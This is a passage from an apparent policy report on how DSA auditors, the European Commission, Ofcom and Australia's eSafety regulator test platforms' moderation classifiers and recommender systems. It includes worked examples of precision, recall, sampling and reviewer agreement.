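Solarova and colleagues observe that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while the other platforms received positive ones despite comparable difficulties. For instance, EY wrote that it had validated "with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube distinguishes minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figure. The comparison covers only the public versions of four reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests.

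A simple experiment can reveal problems that don't appear in documents. TikTok shows users explanations for its recommendations. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which the explanation "You commented on similar videos" appeared on 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who relied on TikTok's own account of its system could have repeated the error.

EY also limited its findings in a general disclaimer. In the YouTube report, it declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". It explained that algorithms may not consistently work as intended and may contain the biases of their programmers, which are problems a regulator would want an auditor to examine. Holznagel calls the disclaimer a white flag. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements.

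The lack of negative conclusions on recommender systems in 2025 is therefore less reassuring than it looks. The duties KPMG counted under this heading concern disclosure and choice. A platform could explain its ranking in plain language, offer a feed without profiling and still recommend dieting videos to vulnerable teenagers. That harm would fall under the duties on systemic risk, on which auditors of several social networks again reached no conclusion. Even on disclosure, auditors commented that many platforms still gave too little detail about how they weight different parameters.

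### X replaces its auditor

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its handling of systemic risks. FTI still assessed X's compliance with those duties in its audit. X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) dates FTI's report to 27 August 2024, four days after the end of the one-year period it covered.

FTI concluded that X had failed to assess properly how its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X told the auditor that it had assessed its data risks separately, but did not produce that assessment. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X had counted the policy only as a safeguard, and FTI said it should also have considered whether leaving the posts up created risks. No other service received a negative conclusion on its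 risk duties that year.

According to Albert, X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. It argued that the law was unclear, that the Commission was still investigating and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. For the second round it hired BDO, an accounting firm that belongs to the European Contact Group.

BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) left ten provisions untested because the Commission was investigating them. These included the systemic risk duties that X had breached, according to FTI, and the duties on manipulative design, the advertising repository and researchers' access to data. BDO gave X a negative overall opinion, but said it would have been "positive with comments" without these gaps.

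BDO's "negative" label for X is misleading because, under the Commission's rules, an overall opinion is negative if the auditor has found a breach of at least one duty, and BDO had found none. In the same round, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram faced the same situation and gave no overall opinion. BDO had not examined the duties covered by FTI's findings, but a reader who sees that X received a negative opinion two years running might assume that BDO had confirmed them.

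For another 14 provisions, BDO assessed only the design of X's processes, because X had reported no cases in which the duties applied. One of these provisions requires X to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. A network of X's size very likely had such users between August 2024 and June 2025, and BDO could have checked by examining a sample of repeat offenders.

X could reasonably expect a member of the European Contact Group to withhold its opinion on the disputed duties, as BDO did. But the sequence of events does not prove that X changed auditors to get a more lenient one. The DSA allows platforms to change firms, some other EU audit rules require it, and AliExpress also switched.

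In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties. X has since promised to improve its advertising repository and researchers' access to public data, two areas BDO had not tested. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with the Digital Services Act* provides for an independent external audit of these changes, separate from the yearly audit.

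X's auditor faces a new problem in the 2026 round. In its risk assessment for the year, X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce. Scott and Jahangir found that X mostly described the danger as coming from images made elsewhere, although the Commission is investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, generated such images. A serious audit would have to challenge that description, but the European Contact Group's guidance gives an auditor grounds for saying nothing about it.

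### Pornhub keeps its auditor

FTI was just as critical of another client, the pornography site Pornhub, which has refused to verify the age of all its visitors. Pornhub argues that the checks would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected this reasoning and in 2026 rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

The dispute is partly about what the law means. The DSA requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect minors, and Pornhub in effect claims that site-wide checks would be disproportionate. Researchers could test some of this argument by measuring how many visitors go elsewhere when a site introduces age checks, and what those visitors find there. FTI nevertheless said that the existing protection was inadequate, while a more cautious firm might have accepted the client's interpretation or declined to judge.

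Pornhub kept FTI as its auditor after the first negative verdict, so platforms do not always replace a critical auditor they pay. But the verdict did not change Pornhub's policy. FTI can repeat its finding every year and Pornhub can keep disagreeing until the Commission or a court settles the matter.

### How much payment explains

Defenders of the scheme can point out that it is only three years old and that auditors have criticized the companies that pay them. In the first round, they gave 16 of 19 services a negative overall opinion. The reports also contain facts that outsiders did not have before. Facebook, for example, defines acting on complaints "without undue delay" as acting within 72 hours, and a regulator or campaign group can now argue that this is too long. The child-protection guidelines suggest that some of the missing criteria will come with time.

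The pattern of negative conclusions also suggests that payment is not the main cause of the weak audits. In 2024, according to KPMG, 31% of conclusions on platforms' general moderation reports were negative, as were 36% of those on the additional figures that online platforms must publish. These duties specify what a company has to report, so an auditor can see what is missing. On systemic risks, where the law is much vaguer, only X received a negative conclusion. Mostly the same firms, paid by the same clients, were stricter about precise duties than about vague ones. An auditor chosen by the regulator would also struggle to apply a vague duty unless somebody first turned it into a criterion.

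The newness of the audits does less to explain why auditors reached no conclusion on some duties under investigation, since this happened again in the second year. Payment does not fully explain these gaps either, because X was paying FTI when FTI judged the disputed duties. The Commission could close the gaps without changing who pays by stating that auditors must reach a conclusion on the evidence available to them. Similarly, it could address the thin testing by turning its recitals on testing algorithms into binding requirements.

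KPMG had difficulty with TikTok's recommender because its access was limited in practice. A regulator's own staff would have had the same problem if TikTok had not kept adequate records, but they could have ordered the company to keep them for the following year, whereas a hired firm can only recommend it.

The commercial relationship does cause two of the faults: the platform can replace a critical auditor, and it can agree on a contract that rules out legal interpretation. Better criteria would not fix either. If the regulator had chosen the firm and written the contract, X could still have disputed FTI's findings, but it could not have replaced FTI with BDO.

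## Regulators that test platforms themselves

A regulator that runs its own audit needs legal powers at almost every step. To compare how often a hate-speech classifier wrongly removes Bulgarian and English posts, for example, it has to demand the removal logs and have engineers explain the thresholds. If the documents look incomplete, it may need to inspect the company's systems. It must then run posts through the classifier, or watch the company do so, and stop the company from deleting the version under test. It can use test accounts to see what happens to posts on the live service. It may also need outside experts, such as Bulgarian linguists, and penalties large enough to deter the company from refusing to cooperate.

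The table compares these powers in three jurisdictions. Australia's column combines the Online Safety Act 2021 with what is known of the Digital Duty of Care Act, which Parliament passed on 25 November 2026.

| Power | EU (DSA) | UK (Online Safety Act 2023) | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes, by request or binding decision (Articles 40 and 67) | Yes, by information notice (section 100) | Yes, by notice under the 2021 Act |
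| Order explanations | Yes, including how algorithms are designed and tested (Article 40(3)) | Yes, in writing or by interview (sections 100 and 106) | Yes, investigators can question people under oath |
| Inspect | Yes (Article 69) | Yes, including by "audit notice" (Schedule 12) | Government proposed stronger monitoring powers in September 2026 |
| Order or watch a test | No express power to order one, but access to algorithms and databases (Article 72) may allow the Commission to run its own | Yes, including live remote viewing (section 100) | September proposal included ad hoc audits |
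| Preserve records | Yes, by retention order (Article 72) | Narrower: destroying information Ofcom has demanded is an offence | Not listed separately in the September proposal |
| Run test accounts | No express rule | No express rule | The bill dealt with them under research and data access |
| Appoint experts | Yes (Article 72) | Yes, at the platform's expense (section 104) | September proposal did not say who would appoint auditors |
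| Punish obstruction | Up to 1% of annual turnover, plus daily penalties | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, plus criminal liability | Civil penalties |

A company may withhold evidence if the fine for doing so is smaller than the fine for what the evidence shows. Under the DSA, the one-off fine for refusing an inspection is at most 1% of annual turnover, compared with 6% for breaching a duty. Additional daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover narrow this gap. At the maximum rate, they would total 1% of annual turnover after 73 days and 6% after about 14 months. In the UK, the ceiling is 10% both for ignoring an information notice and for breaching a safety duty, so a company has less to gain by withholding evidence.

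### How the European Commission has used its powers

Articles 40 and 72 of the DSA let the European Commission demand data and access to algorithms to monitor compliance, even if it does not suspect a breach, so these powers suit an audit. In October 2024, for example, the Commission asked YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok to explain how their recommender systems work and what part they play in amplifying risks. The companies had about six weeks to reply.

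The Commission went further in January 2025 with X, which it was already investigating. It gave the company four weeks to hand over internal documents on its recommender system and recent changes to it, and ordered it to keep documents on any future changes until the end of the year. It also demanded access to some of X's commercial APIs, through which Commission staff could collect data on moderation and on how widely accounts' posts spread.

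The retention order addresses the problem of missing records that KPMG had at TikTok. The interfaces come closest to a test, because they let officials gather evidence without relying on X's own account. But the Commission did not announce how it would measure amplification or how much would be too much, so there was no published criterion for judging the evidence.

The Commission first fined X in December 2025, two years after opening its investigation. The fine was for breaches of transparency duties and did not cover the recommender. Transparency duties are precise, so breaches of them are easier to prove than a failure to reduce a systemic risk.

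In January 2026, after users had prompted Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, the Commission extended the retention order to cover documents about the chatbot until the end of 2026. On 26 January it opened the formal investigation into Grok to examine whether X had assessed the risks before adding the chatbot's features to its service. It also widened the older investigation to include X's switch to a recommender based on Grok. The Commission can establish whether X had a suitable assessment before the launch without testing Grok. To check whether X's later safeguards work, officials could send Grok several hundred prompts of the kind that had produced the images, record how often it complied, and repeat the test after each update.

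The Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok in February 2026 concern design more directly. It provisionally concluded that infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender made the app addictive, and that TikTok had not properly assessed the harm. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. It listed as evidence TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, the company's answers to questions, scientific research and interviews with experts, but no experiment of its own.

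For some of these questions, internal data are better evidence than an outside test. TikTok knows how many minutes its registered minors spend on the app after midnight, which test accounts could not establish. But the total does not show how much of that viewing autoplay causes, since teenagers who cannot sleep may open the app more. A platform could measure autoplay's effect by switching it off for a randomly chosen half of its users and comparing the two groups. Article 40(3) covers the testing of algorithms as well as their design, so the Commission can ask TikTok about any such experiment it has already run. A regulator-run audit would publish the estimated effect, so that readers could judge whether the remedy is proportionate.

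In October 2025, the Commission provisionally found that Meta made it needlessly hard to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram. Officials can test a reporting form by filling it in and counting the steps. They would need a different kind of evidence to show how often Meta's reviewers reach the wrong decision.

The Commission did disclose a test in its case against Temu, an online marketplace. Its preliminary findings of July 2025 drew on a mystery shopping exercise, which indicated that shoppers were very likely to come across illegal products among goods such as baby toys and small electronics. The exercise checked what the marketplace sold and did not isolate the effect of the recommender, but it shows that the Commission can gather its own evidence and rely on it in a case. An audit would also have to publish how many products the shoppers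 sampled, how they chose them and what share broke the rules.

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which the Commission opened in Seville in April 2023, provides much of the technical expertise for such work. The centre is part of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, and employs data scientists, social scientists and legal experts to help analyse platforms' algorithms. It advises the enforcement team but cannot impose fines. Keeping testing separate from punishment protects the findings only if the centre can publish results that the enforcement team finds inconvenient.

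### Ofcom's power to order a test

Section 100 of the UK's Online Safety Act is the clearest testing power in the table. Ofcom can require a company to carry out a test or demonstration that it describes, and can watch the results remotely in real time. For example, Ofcom could supply 2,000 posts that its own reviewers have already judged, have the platform run them through its moderation classifier, and record every score. If the company first saw the posts on the day of the test, it couldn't tune the classifier to them beforehand.

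Such a test has two weak points. The company might run the posts through a copy of the classifier that differs from the live one, so Ofcom would need records showing which version serves users. A classifier's score is also only one step towards removal, since the author's history, user reports and human reviewers may affect the outcome on the live service. Ofcom could check for these effects by comparing the test scores with the platform's logs of what happened to similar posts.

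Under section 104, Ofcom can also commission a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert whom it appoints or approves. The platform pays for the report. This corresponds to a regulator-commissioned audit, since Ofcom controls the appointment and can decide what the report must cover. British financial regulators have used a similar power over banks for more than two decades.

Ofcom's early fines under the Act provide little evidence of how either power works on an algorithm. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring requests for information. Two months later it fined the pornography company AVS Group £1 million for failing to introduce robust age checks. An official can find a missing age check by visiting the site, but a recommender that shows self-harm videos to a small minority of teenagers is much harder to detect, and section 100 is more useful for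 that.

An earlier case shows why a regulator should not rely on information requests alone. Under a previous regime for video-sharing services, Ofcom asked TikTok how many families used its parental controls. TikTok supplied figures in September 2023, later admitted they were inaccurate, and did not provide reliable ones until March 2024. Ofcom had to drop the information from a report on child safety, and fined the company £1.875 million. Ofcom learned of the error from TikTok, and otherwise could have found it only by checking the underlying records.

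Information requests have the advantage of speed. When the images made with Grok became a scandal, Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026, demanded an explanation by 9 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January, two weeks before the Commission opened its own.

### Australia's Digital Duty of Care

Australia's new law requires online services to prevent foreseeable harm instead of only removing harmful material after a complaint. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports that the law passed the Senate 36 to 23, after the government made a deal with the Greens. The government had proposed a maximum penalty of A$109 million, which the Greens' amendments raised to 5% of a company's global revenue. For a company with revenue of A$150 billion, that would be A$7.5 billion.

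The law also requires annual risk assessments and lets users opt out of algorithmic feeds (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). The opt-out is convenient to audit because the criterion is already almost defined. A regulator could switch off the algorithmic feed on 500 accounts and check each day for a month whether the setting persists and the feed's order really changes. People can also now sue platforms for damages without going through the regulator (Information Age, 2026, *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions*). These lawsuits might make internal documents public, though the litigants would choose which systems to examine.

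The law's effect on audits is less certain. The plans the government announced on 8 September included "ad-hoc audit requirements on certain services" and stronger powers to monitor, investigate and gather evidence, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026). This wording could mean that the eSafety Commissioner would audit a platform herself, or that she would order the platform to hire a firm. The second arrangement could reproduce the faults of the DSA's audits.

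By November the audits were less prominent. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) lists transparency measures, compliance and investigative powers, and research and data access in its outline of the bill's main provisions, but has no heading for audits. The investigative powers may still include an audit power, but a platform or campaign group would need to check the Act to confirm this.

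The same outline lists "sock puppet identities" under research and data access, next to the schemes for sharing data. A sock puppet is an account that an auditor runs while posing as a user, such as a 14-year-old girl interested in fitness. The placement suggests that the provision is meant at least partly for research, but leaves unclear whether outside researchers, eSafety's own staff or both may use such accounts. An explicit legal basis would help either group, because platforms generally forbid false identities and can close the accounts or threaten the people who run them.

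The duty of care's starting date depends on when the law receives royal assent and whether Parliament kept the original timetable. In the September draft, the Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), new powers to have material taken down begin the day after assent, and the duty of care begins 12 months later. If assent comes before the end of 2026, the duty would apply from around the end of 2027 on that timetable. The opposition has promised to repeal the law if it wins the 2028 election, so eSafety may not have time to complete a full audit before the vote.

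The duty may also be too narrow for some audits. In an analysis of the September draft, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2026) argued that the planned duty was unlikely to extend in practice to risks to elections, media freedom or free expression, all of which the DSA covers. If the final Act has the same limits, eSafety could audit how many violent threats a classifier misses, but would have a weaker basis for measuring how many lawful posts it wrongly deletes. This would be a serious gap because reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other.

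A separate 2026 bill about the ban on social media accounts for under-16s would let eSafety demand information and documents from third parties. The Institute of Public Affairs, a think tank that opposes the ban, says in *Coercive new powers for eSafety to enforce u16 social media ban* (2026) that this would encourage "regulatory fishing expeditions". The objection has some force if the regulator can ask anyone for anything. But platforms often buy age checks and moderation from contractors, so an auditor who can question only the platform may never get the contractors' error rates. Limiting such demands to records that a published audit criterion requires would address much of the concern.

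eSafety's published work so far shows what a regulator can and cannot learn by asking companies questions. AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner* (2026) describes a July report which found that many platforms had declined to fix serious gaps in their defences against sexual extortion. Some did not use available software that recognises the scripts offenders typically follow. A regulator can learn from a company's answers that it lacks such software, but if the company does use it, the regulator needs a test to find out whether it catches 90% of the scripts or 30%.

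Companies can also refuse to answer. In October 2023, eSafety fined the platform X A$610,500 for failing to answer questions about how it dealt with child sexual abuse material. X argued that the notice had gone to Twitter Inc., which had ceased to exist in a merger. A court rejected this argument a year later, and another court rejected X's appeal in July 2025. By then, even complete answers would have described the platform as it was more than two years earlier.

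### Staff, money and skills

Julie Inman Grant, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, has called for regulators to acquire the technical skills and the powers to examine platforms and AI systems independently. In a statement marking ten years in the role, covered in Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*, she argued that companies' policies and assurances are not enough to establish whether their safeguards work. Building those skills is difficult for her own office, which has no permanent employees of its own and draws its staff from Australia's communications regulator. In 2023 the government raised the office's basic funding from A$10.3 million to A$42.5 million a year, but that money also has to pay for handling complaints and educating the public.

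The European regulators are larger. The Commission had more than 100 people working on the DSA in early 2025 and planned to reach 200 by the end of that year. For 2024 it charged the designated services about €58 million in supervisory fees, roughly Meta's revenue for three and a half hours. Ofcom had nearly 350 people working on online safety when the UK's law passed in October 2023, and planned to hire about 100 more.

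These totals are a poor guide to how many audits a regulator could run, because most of the staff are lawyers, policy specialists and case handlers. A team that audits a classifier needs someone to extract the data, a statistician to design the sample, a machine-learning engineer, reviewers who know the language, a lawyer and a manager. If a team of six takes a year to audit one system, 30 specialists can complete five audits a year. If each of the EU's 28 designated services had three systems worth auditing, the Commission would need almost 17 years to audit every system once, and most of the systems would have changed substantially by then.

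A regulator therefore has to prioritize the systems where an error would do the most harm, and reuse its tools. Software that samples removals from one platform's logs may need only modest changes for the next. Combining teams from several authorities would also help, and Article 72 lets the Commission appoint experts from national authorities that agree to lend them.

It is uncertain how much national authorities can offer. MedDMO's *DSA implementation in practice* (2026), a survey of 14 of the EU's national Digital Services Coordinators in June and July 2026, starts from the premise that the DSA's daily operation depends on national institutions and their resources. Some countries were slow to set up even the institutions. In May 2025 the Commission took Czechia, Cyprus, Poland, Portugal and Spain to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to appoint a coordinator or give it the powers it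 needed. An authority in that position has no staff to lend, even though an audit of moderation in its country's language may need native speakers.

The cost to platforms is also hard to estimate. The Australian government estimates that its reforms will cost businesses A$1.4 million a year on average, according to the Office of Impact Analysis. But the figure covers only Australian businesses, so it is almost no help in estimating what an audit would cost Google or Meta.

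### The stages of a regulator-run audit

A single audit of the Bulgarian classifier might follow the timetable below. The durations are estimates for a cooperative platform and an experienced team.

| Stage | Main task | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | Review complaints, appeals and the platform's own risk assessment | 1 month |
| Fix the criterion | Publish a draft, consult and set the threshold | 2 months |
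| Secure evidence | Obtain logs, model versions and explanations | 3 months |
| Test | Sample posts, review them and analyse the results | 2 months |
| Hear the platform | Let the company check the facts and respond | 2 months |
| Publish | Redact, edit and release the report | 1 month |
| Retest | Repeat the test on new posts, starting six months after publication | 3 months |

On this timetable, the public would see the first results after 11 months and the retest results after about 20. The Commission took about two years to reach its preliminary findings on TikTok's design, but that investigation covered a much broader question and had to support a possible fine.

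The regulator should send the retention order on the first day, before it settles the criterion. Otherwise the company might replace the classifier during the consultation and delete the old version, perhaps as a matter of routine. The order should list the model, its thresholds, the records of removals and appeals, and the instructions to human reviewers. A vague order to keep "all relevant data" would take a lot of work to obey, and the company could easily dispute what it covers.

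Choosing the question first keeps the audit from becoming a general search for faults. Appeals might show that Bulgarian users win 40% of their cases and English users 20%. That would be a good reason to test the classifier in Bulgarian, though not proof that it is worse in that language, because appeals are a skewed sample. In the consultation that follows, Bulgarian speakers, the platform and other researchers can object to the definition of hate speech before anyone knows the result.

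Once the regulator publishes the criterion, the company knows what the audit will measure. This is harmless if the company responds by making its classifier more accurate on all Bulgarian posts, and that improvement may be the audit's quickest benefit. The regulator should still keep the sample and the exact dates secret.

The three months for securing evidence are the least predictable part. The Commission gave X four weeks to produce documents, but a first delivery is often incomplete, and engineers have to explain what each field in a log means. A legal dispute could add months or years, during which the regulator can run outside tests and train its reviewers.

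People do most of the testing. Suppose the team samples 6,000 removed posts, half in each language, and two reviewers spend three minutes each on every post. That takes 600 hours. If the reviewers disagree on a tenth of the posts and a senior colleague needs ten minutes to settle each one, that adds 100 hours. Four reviewers and one senior colleague could finish in about five weeks, leaving three or four weeks for analysis.

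The company should then see the findings and enough of the evidence to check them. It may know that a batch of posts came from a spam attack, or that the logs recorded some removals twice. The DSA guarantees companies at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings in a formal case, which is too short to recheck thousands of verdicts. Two months would be fairer, provided the regulator sets the deadline in advance and publishes the company's response with the report. The regulator should recalculate the result if the company corrects a fact, but not if the company only objects to the threshold, which it could have done during the consultation.

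The retest should use the same criterion and a fresh sample of posts. If wrongful removals in Bulgarian fell from 9% to 5% while those in English stayed at 4%, the company could show that its moderation in Bulgarian had improved after its changes. The regulator should also check how much hate speech the classifier now misses, because the company could quickly reduce wrongful removals by deleting fewer posts of every kind.

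## Measuring reliability

People use the word "reliability" for at least four properties of an AI system, and a system can have one without the others. The most familiar is correctness, or how often the system gets the right result. Consistency is whether it gives the same result for the same or slightly reworded input. A classifier that removes a threat but leaves up the same threat with one letter changed to a number is inconsistent, even if its overall error rate is low. Chatbots are less consistent because their answers vary by design. If a chatbot gives the right voting deadline 90% of the time, the chance that ten people who ask will all get the right one is 35%.

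Stability is whether performance holds up over time. DSA auditors rely on techniques from financial auditing, which, as Solarova and colleagues point out, assume that a control that works today will work tomorrow unless somebody deliberately changes it. But a moderation classifier can get worse even if nobody touches it, because users invent new slurs and spellings. To find the cause of a decline, a regulator can test the classifier every month on a fixed set of posts and a fresh one. If results fall on the fixed set, the company has changed the software, whereas a fall only on the fresh set means the posts have changed in ways the software doesn't handle.

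An average can hide a system's failures in particular languages or situations. For example, a system may perform badly in Bulgarian, on sarcasm or in the hours after a terrorist attack, even if it performs well elsewhere.

### Precision, recall and accuracy

Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts in a week, and 5,000 of them break a platform's rule on hate speech. The classifier removes 4,500 posts, of which 3,600 were violations. It has therefore removed 900 permitted posts by mistake and missed 1,400 violations. Four standard measures describe this result:

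- precision = violations removed ÷ all posts removed = 3,600 ÷ 4,500 = 80%
- recall = violations removed ÷ all violations = 3,600 ÷ 5,000 = 72%
- false-positive rate = permitted posts removed ÷ all permitted posts = 900 ÷ 995,000 = 0.09%
- accuracy = correct decisions ÷ all decisions = 997,700 ÷ 1,000,000 = 99.77%

When violations are rare, accuracy is almost useless to a regulator. In this example, a filter that removed nothing would score 99.5%. The false-positive rate can mislead too. The platform could truthfully say that it wrongly removes fewer than one in 1,000 permitted posts, even though one in five of its removals is a mistake.

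Precision also depends on how common violations are. If only 1,000 of the million posts broke the rule, and the classifier kept the same recall and false-positive rate, it would remove 720 violations and about 900 permitted posts. Its precision would fall from 80% to 44%. A regulator that compares precision on two platforms may therefore be partly measuring how common hate speech is on each.

The overall recall of 72% could hide a serious failure in a small language. If 100 of the 5,000 violations were in Bulgarian, the classifier could catch only 23% of those and still reach 72% overall by catching 73% of the rest.

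### Why recall is hard to audit

An auditor can estimate precision with little work by reviewing a sample of removed posts, if the platform has kept them. In the example, reviewing 500 randomly chosen removals would give a 95% confidence interval of about 77% to 83%.

Appeals cannot replace such a sample. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, reports that Meta's actions against adult nudity roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that Meta was wrongly removing more posts, but appeals are too skewed a sample to measure the precision of its removals.

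Recall is harder to estimate because the missed violations are scattered among the 995,500 posts that the platform left up. A random sample of 10,000 of those posts would contain about 14 violations. Such a small count varies a lot by chance, so an auditor who found 14 could conclude only that the classifier had missed between 760 and 2,340 violations, which puts recall between about 61% and 83%. If the audit criterion required 70%, the auditor could not say whether the platform had passed. Halving the range would require a sample of about 40,000 posts, which would take each reviewer 2,000 hours at three minutes a post.

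Stratified sampling is more efficient. The auditor divides the posts into groups, samples most heavily where violations are likely, and weights each group by its true size. Suppose 50,000 of the posts left up had either a middling classifier score or a user complaint, and these contain 1,350 of the 1,400 missed violations. The auditor reviews 5,000 of these posts and 5,000 of the other 945,500.

The suspicious sample should contain about 135 violations, which implies between 1,140 and 1,560 in the whole suspicious group. If the other posts contained none, recall would be between 70% and 76%. The auditor will probably find no violations in the second sample, but up to about 570 could still remain among the posts it represents. Allowing for them widens the range to between 63% and 76%. That is 13 percentage points, down from 22 with the same 10,000 reviews.

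The auditor should take the second sample even though it will probably turn up nothing, because a new Bulgarian slur that the classifier does not recognise and nobody reports would be among those 945,500 posts. The auditor should also sample each language separately, because a sample of the whole platform may include very few Bulgarian posts.

### Deciding what counts as correct

These calculations assume that somebody knows which posts break the rule, but reviewers disagree about irony, quoted insults and slurs reclaimed by the people they target. A regulator therefore needs a written protocol that defines the violation, gives examples and states what context reviewers will see. The two reviewers of each post should work independently, without knowing the classifier's decision.

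The regulator should also publish how often the two agreed. The raw percentage is flattering when violations are rare, because two reviewers who approve nearly everything will usually agree. Cohen's kappa, a common agreement score, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers each call 10% of 1,000 posts violations and agree on 92% of the posts. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is only 0.56. Of the 100 posts that the first reviewer called violations, the second also called 60 violations.

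Even careful reviewers can distort an estimate of recall. Suppose they find all 14 violations in the random sample of 10,000 posts left up, but also wrongly label one in 1,000 permitted posts as a violation. That adds ten false violations and lowers the estimated recall from 72% to 60%. Rechecking every apparent violation would correct this with little work, since there are so few. The auditor should also recheck some of the posts that reviewers approved, because otherwise the corrections can only raise the platform's estimated recall.

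Companies have used disagreement among reviewers as a reason not to publish accuracy figures. In 2019, experts commissioned by Facebook urged it to release precision and recall. According to Davy, Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such figures, although it already used such figures internally. A regulator could handle ambiguous cases by publishing two results, one for all posts and one for those on which reviewers agreed. It should also state whether "correct" refers to the law or to the platform's own rules, since the rules can prohibit lawful posts.

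### What platforms publish

The largest platforms must report on their moderation twice a year. The first reports to use a common EU template were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). The template covers the accuracy, precision and recall of automated moderation, overall and in each of the EU's 24 official languages. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that eight social networks reported for July to December 2025.

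The last column of the table is an inference from the other three. If they describe the same set of posts, the share of violations in that set must be:

share = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations among the posts tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% (rounded) | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
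| Instagram | 100% (rounded) | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3–10% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | Roughly 75% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible (over 100%) |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | About 59% |

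The platforms appear to have tested their classifiers in very different ways. It is hard to believe that 96% of TikTok videos break its rules, so TikTok may have tested its software on videos that another system had already flagged. High recall on such a sample reveals little about violations that no system flagged. Facebook's figures look more like results from a test on ordinary posts. TikTok's recall is far higher than Facebook's, but this may be because Facebook's test was harder.

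Taken literally, YouTube's figure means that its software catches three in every 2,000 violations in users' content, so YouTube probably counted misses differently from the other platforms. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of posts, because 94% precision and 95% recall would make accuracy at least about 89%, and Snapchat reported less.

Comparisons between languages are harder still. Facebook and Instagram reported figures for all 24 languages, but X reported them for only seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, which is a poor substitute in multilingual countries such as Belgium, or for Bulgarian speakers in Germany. Pinterest gave no breakdown at all. Trujillo and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether LinkedIn reported by language or by country.

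It is also unclear which decisions the figures cover. Platforms must record individual moderation decisions in a public EU database and state whether software made them. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their transparency reports, but labelled none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. X labelled almost all of its decisions there as manual, although it typically made them on the day the content appeared.

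Davy called the accuracy indicators that platforms had published under the DSA essentially meaningless. The new template includes the precision and recall figures he wanted, but he notes that the rules behind it prescribe a format without defining the measures. Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions and automatic checks before publication. A simple check could reject impossible combinations like Snapchat's. To make the remaining figures comparable, the European Commission would have to specify how platforms draw and label the sample, and require them to publish the number of posts tested.

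### Does "not interested" work?

An auditor can test whether a recommender system's controls work, such as whether pressing "not interested" on a gambling video reduces the number of gambling videos that follow. This test is useful because recommender systems have no list of correct answers to compare with.

The test needs a control group, because recommendations change even when users do not press the button. Suppose gambling videos fall from 10% to 6% of recommendations for users who press it, and from 10% to 9% for similar users who do not. The button then accounts for three of the four percentage points. EY's before-and-after comparison at YouTube could not have separated the button's effect from other changes in recommendations. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) describes how to gather the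 data with sock-puppet accounts or with real users who record what they see.

The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, ran a test of this kind on YouTube in 2022. More than 22,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting videos. Depending on the volunteer's group, the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, in the control group, nothing. Mozilla then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones. Compared with the control group, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, the dislike button 12%, and "Not interested" 11%.

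The volunteers were not typical users, and YouTube may have changed its software in the years since. YouTube also objected that its controls are not meant to block whole topics or viewpoints. This is a reasonable objection to the criterion, since a user who rejects one video about football may still want others. But few people would expect a button labelled "Not interested" to leave 89% of similar recommendations in place. A regulator could ask the platform to state beforehand what each control should achieve, publish that statement and test the control against it.

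### Chatbots and the news

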